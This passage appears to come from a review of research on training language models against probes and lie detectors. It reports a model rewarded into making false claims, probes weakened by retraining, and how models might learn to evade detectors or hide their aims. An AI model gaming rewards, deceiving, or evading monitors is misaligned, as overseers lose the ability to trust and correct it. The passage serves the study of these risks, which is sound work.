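The strongest argument against training on internal signals is that people need evidence that training hasn't influenced. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, but they also rewarded it for claiming without proof that the statement follows. Under some reward settings, the model came to make this claim almost every time, even when it was false. Yet a probe fitted before training could still detect from the model's activations whether the statement followed. Because the training had not used the probe, the probe remained an independent check on the model's answers.

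Nanda takes this concern seriously but doubts that current tools are reliable enough to be the final test. Interpretability also includes many methods, and training against one may leave the others intact. Nanda worried most about probes that engineers keep refitting, because the model might stop representing the property in a way that probes can detect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new probes still worked after training with updated ones. When the researchers instead fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, some of the model's later layers became harder to read, which is the kind of damage Nanda worried about, though it was limited.

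Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in labeling only when the detectors catch more than 90% of lies and training strongly penalizes drift from an honest model. They prefer methods such as DPO, which give the model less chance to explore, and advise keeping a separate monitor out of training.

### How far small models can show the way

The probe-trained models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained only briefly. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers changed each model at most 50 times, and Prasad and colleagues ran 360 steps. A training run at a leading company could give a model far more opportunities to find a probe's weaknesses.

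It is unclear whether such training would be safer with larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors became more accurate as models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the models' lying did not clearly rise or fall. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so the few lies that a good detector misses might be enough to teach a model how to evade it. Companies also tend to use weaker drift penalties when they train reasoning models, and the drift penalty was one of the main protections in the experiment.

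The models that became less harmful had complied openly before training, so there was little reason for their activations to disguise harm. A model that already concealed its aims would be a much harder test, and success with openly compliant models is weak evidence of how that test would turn out.
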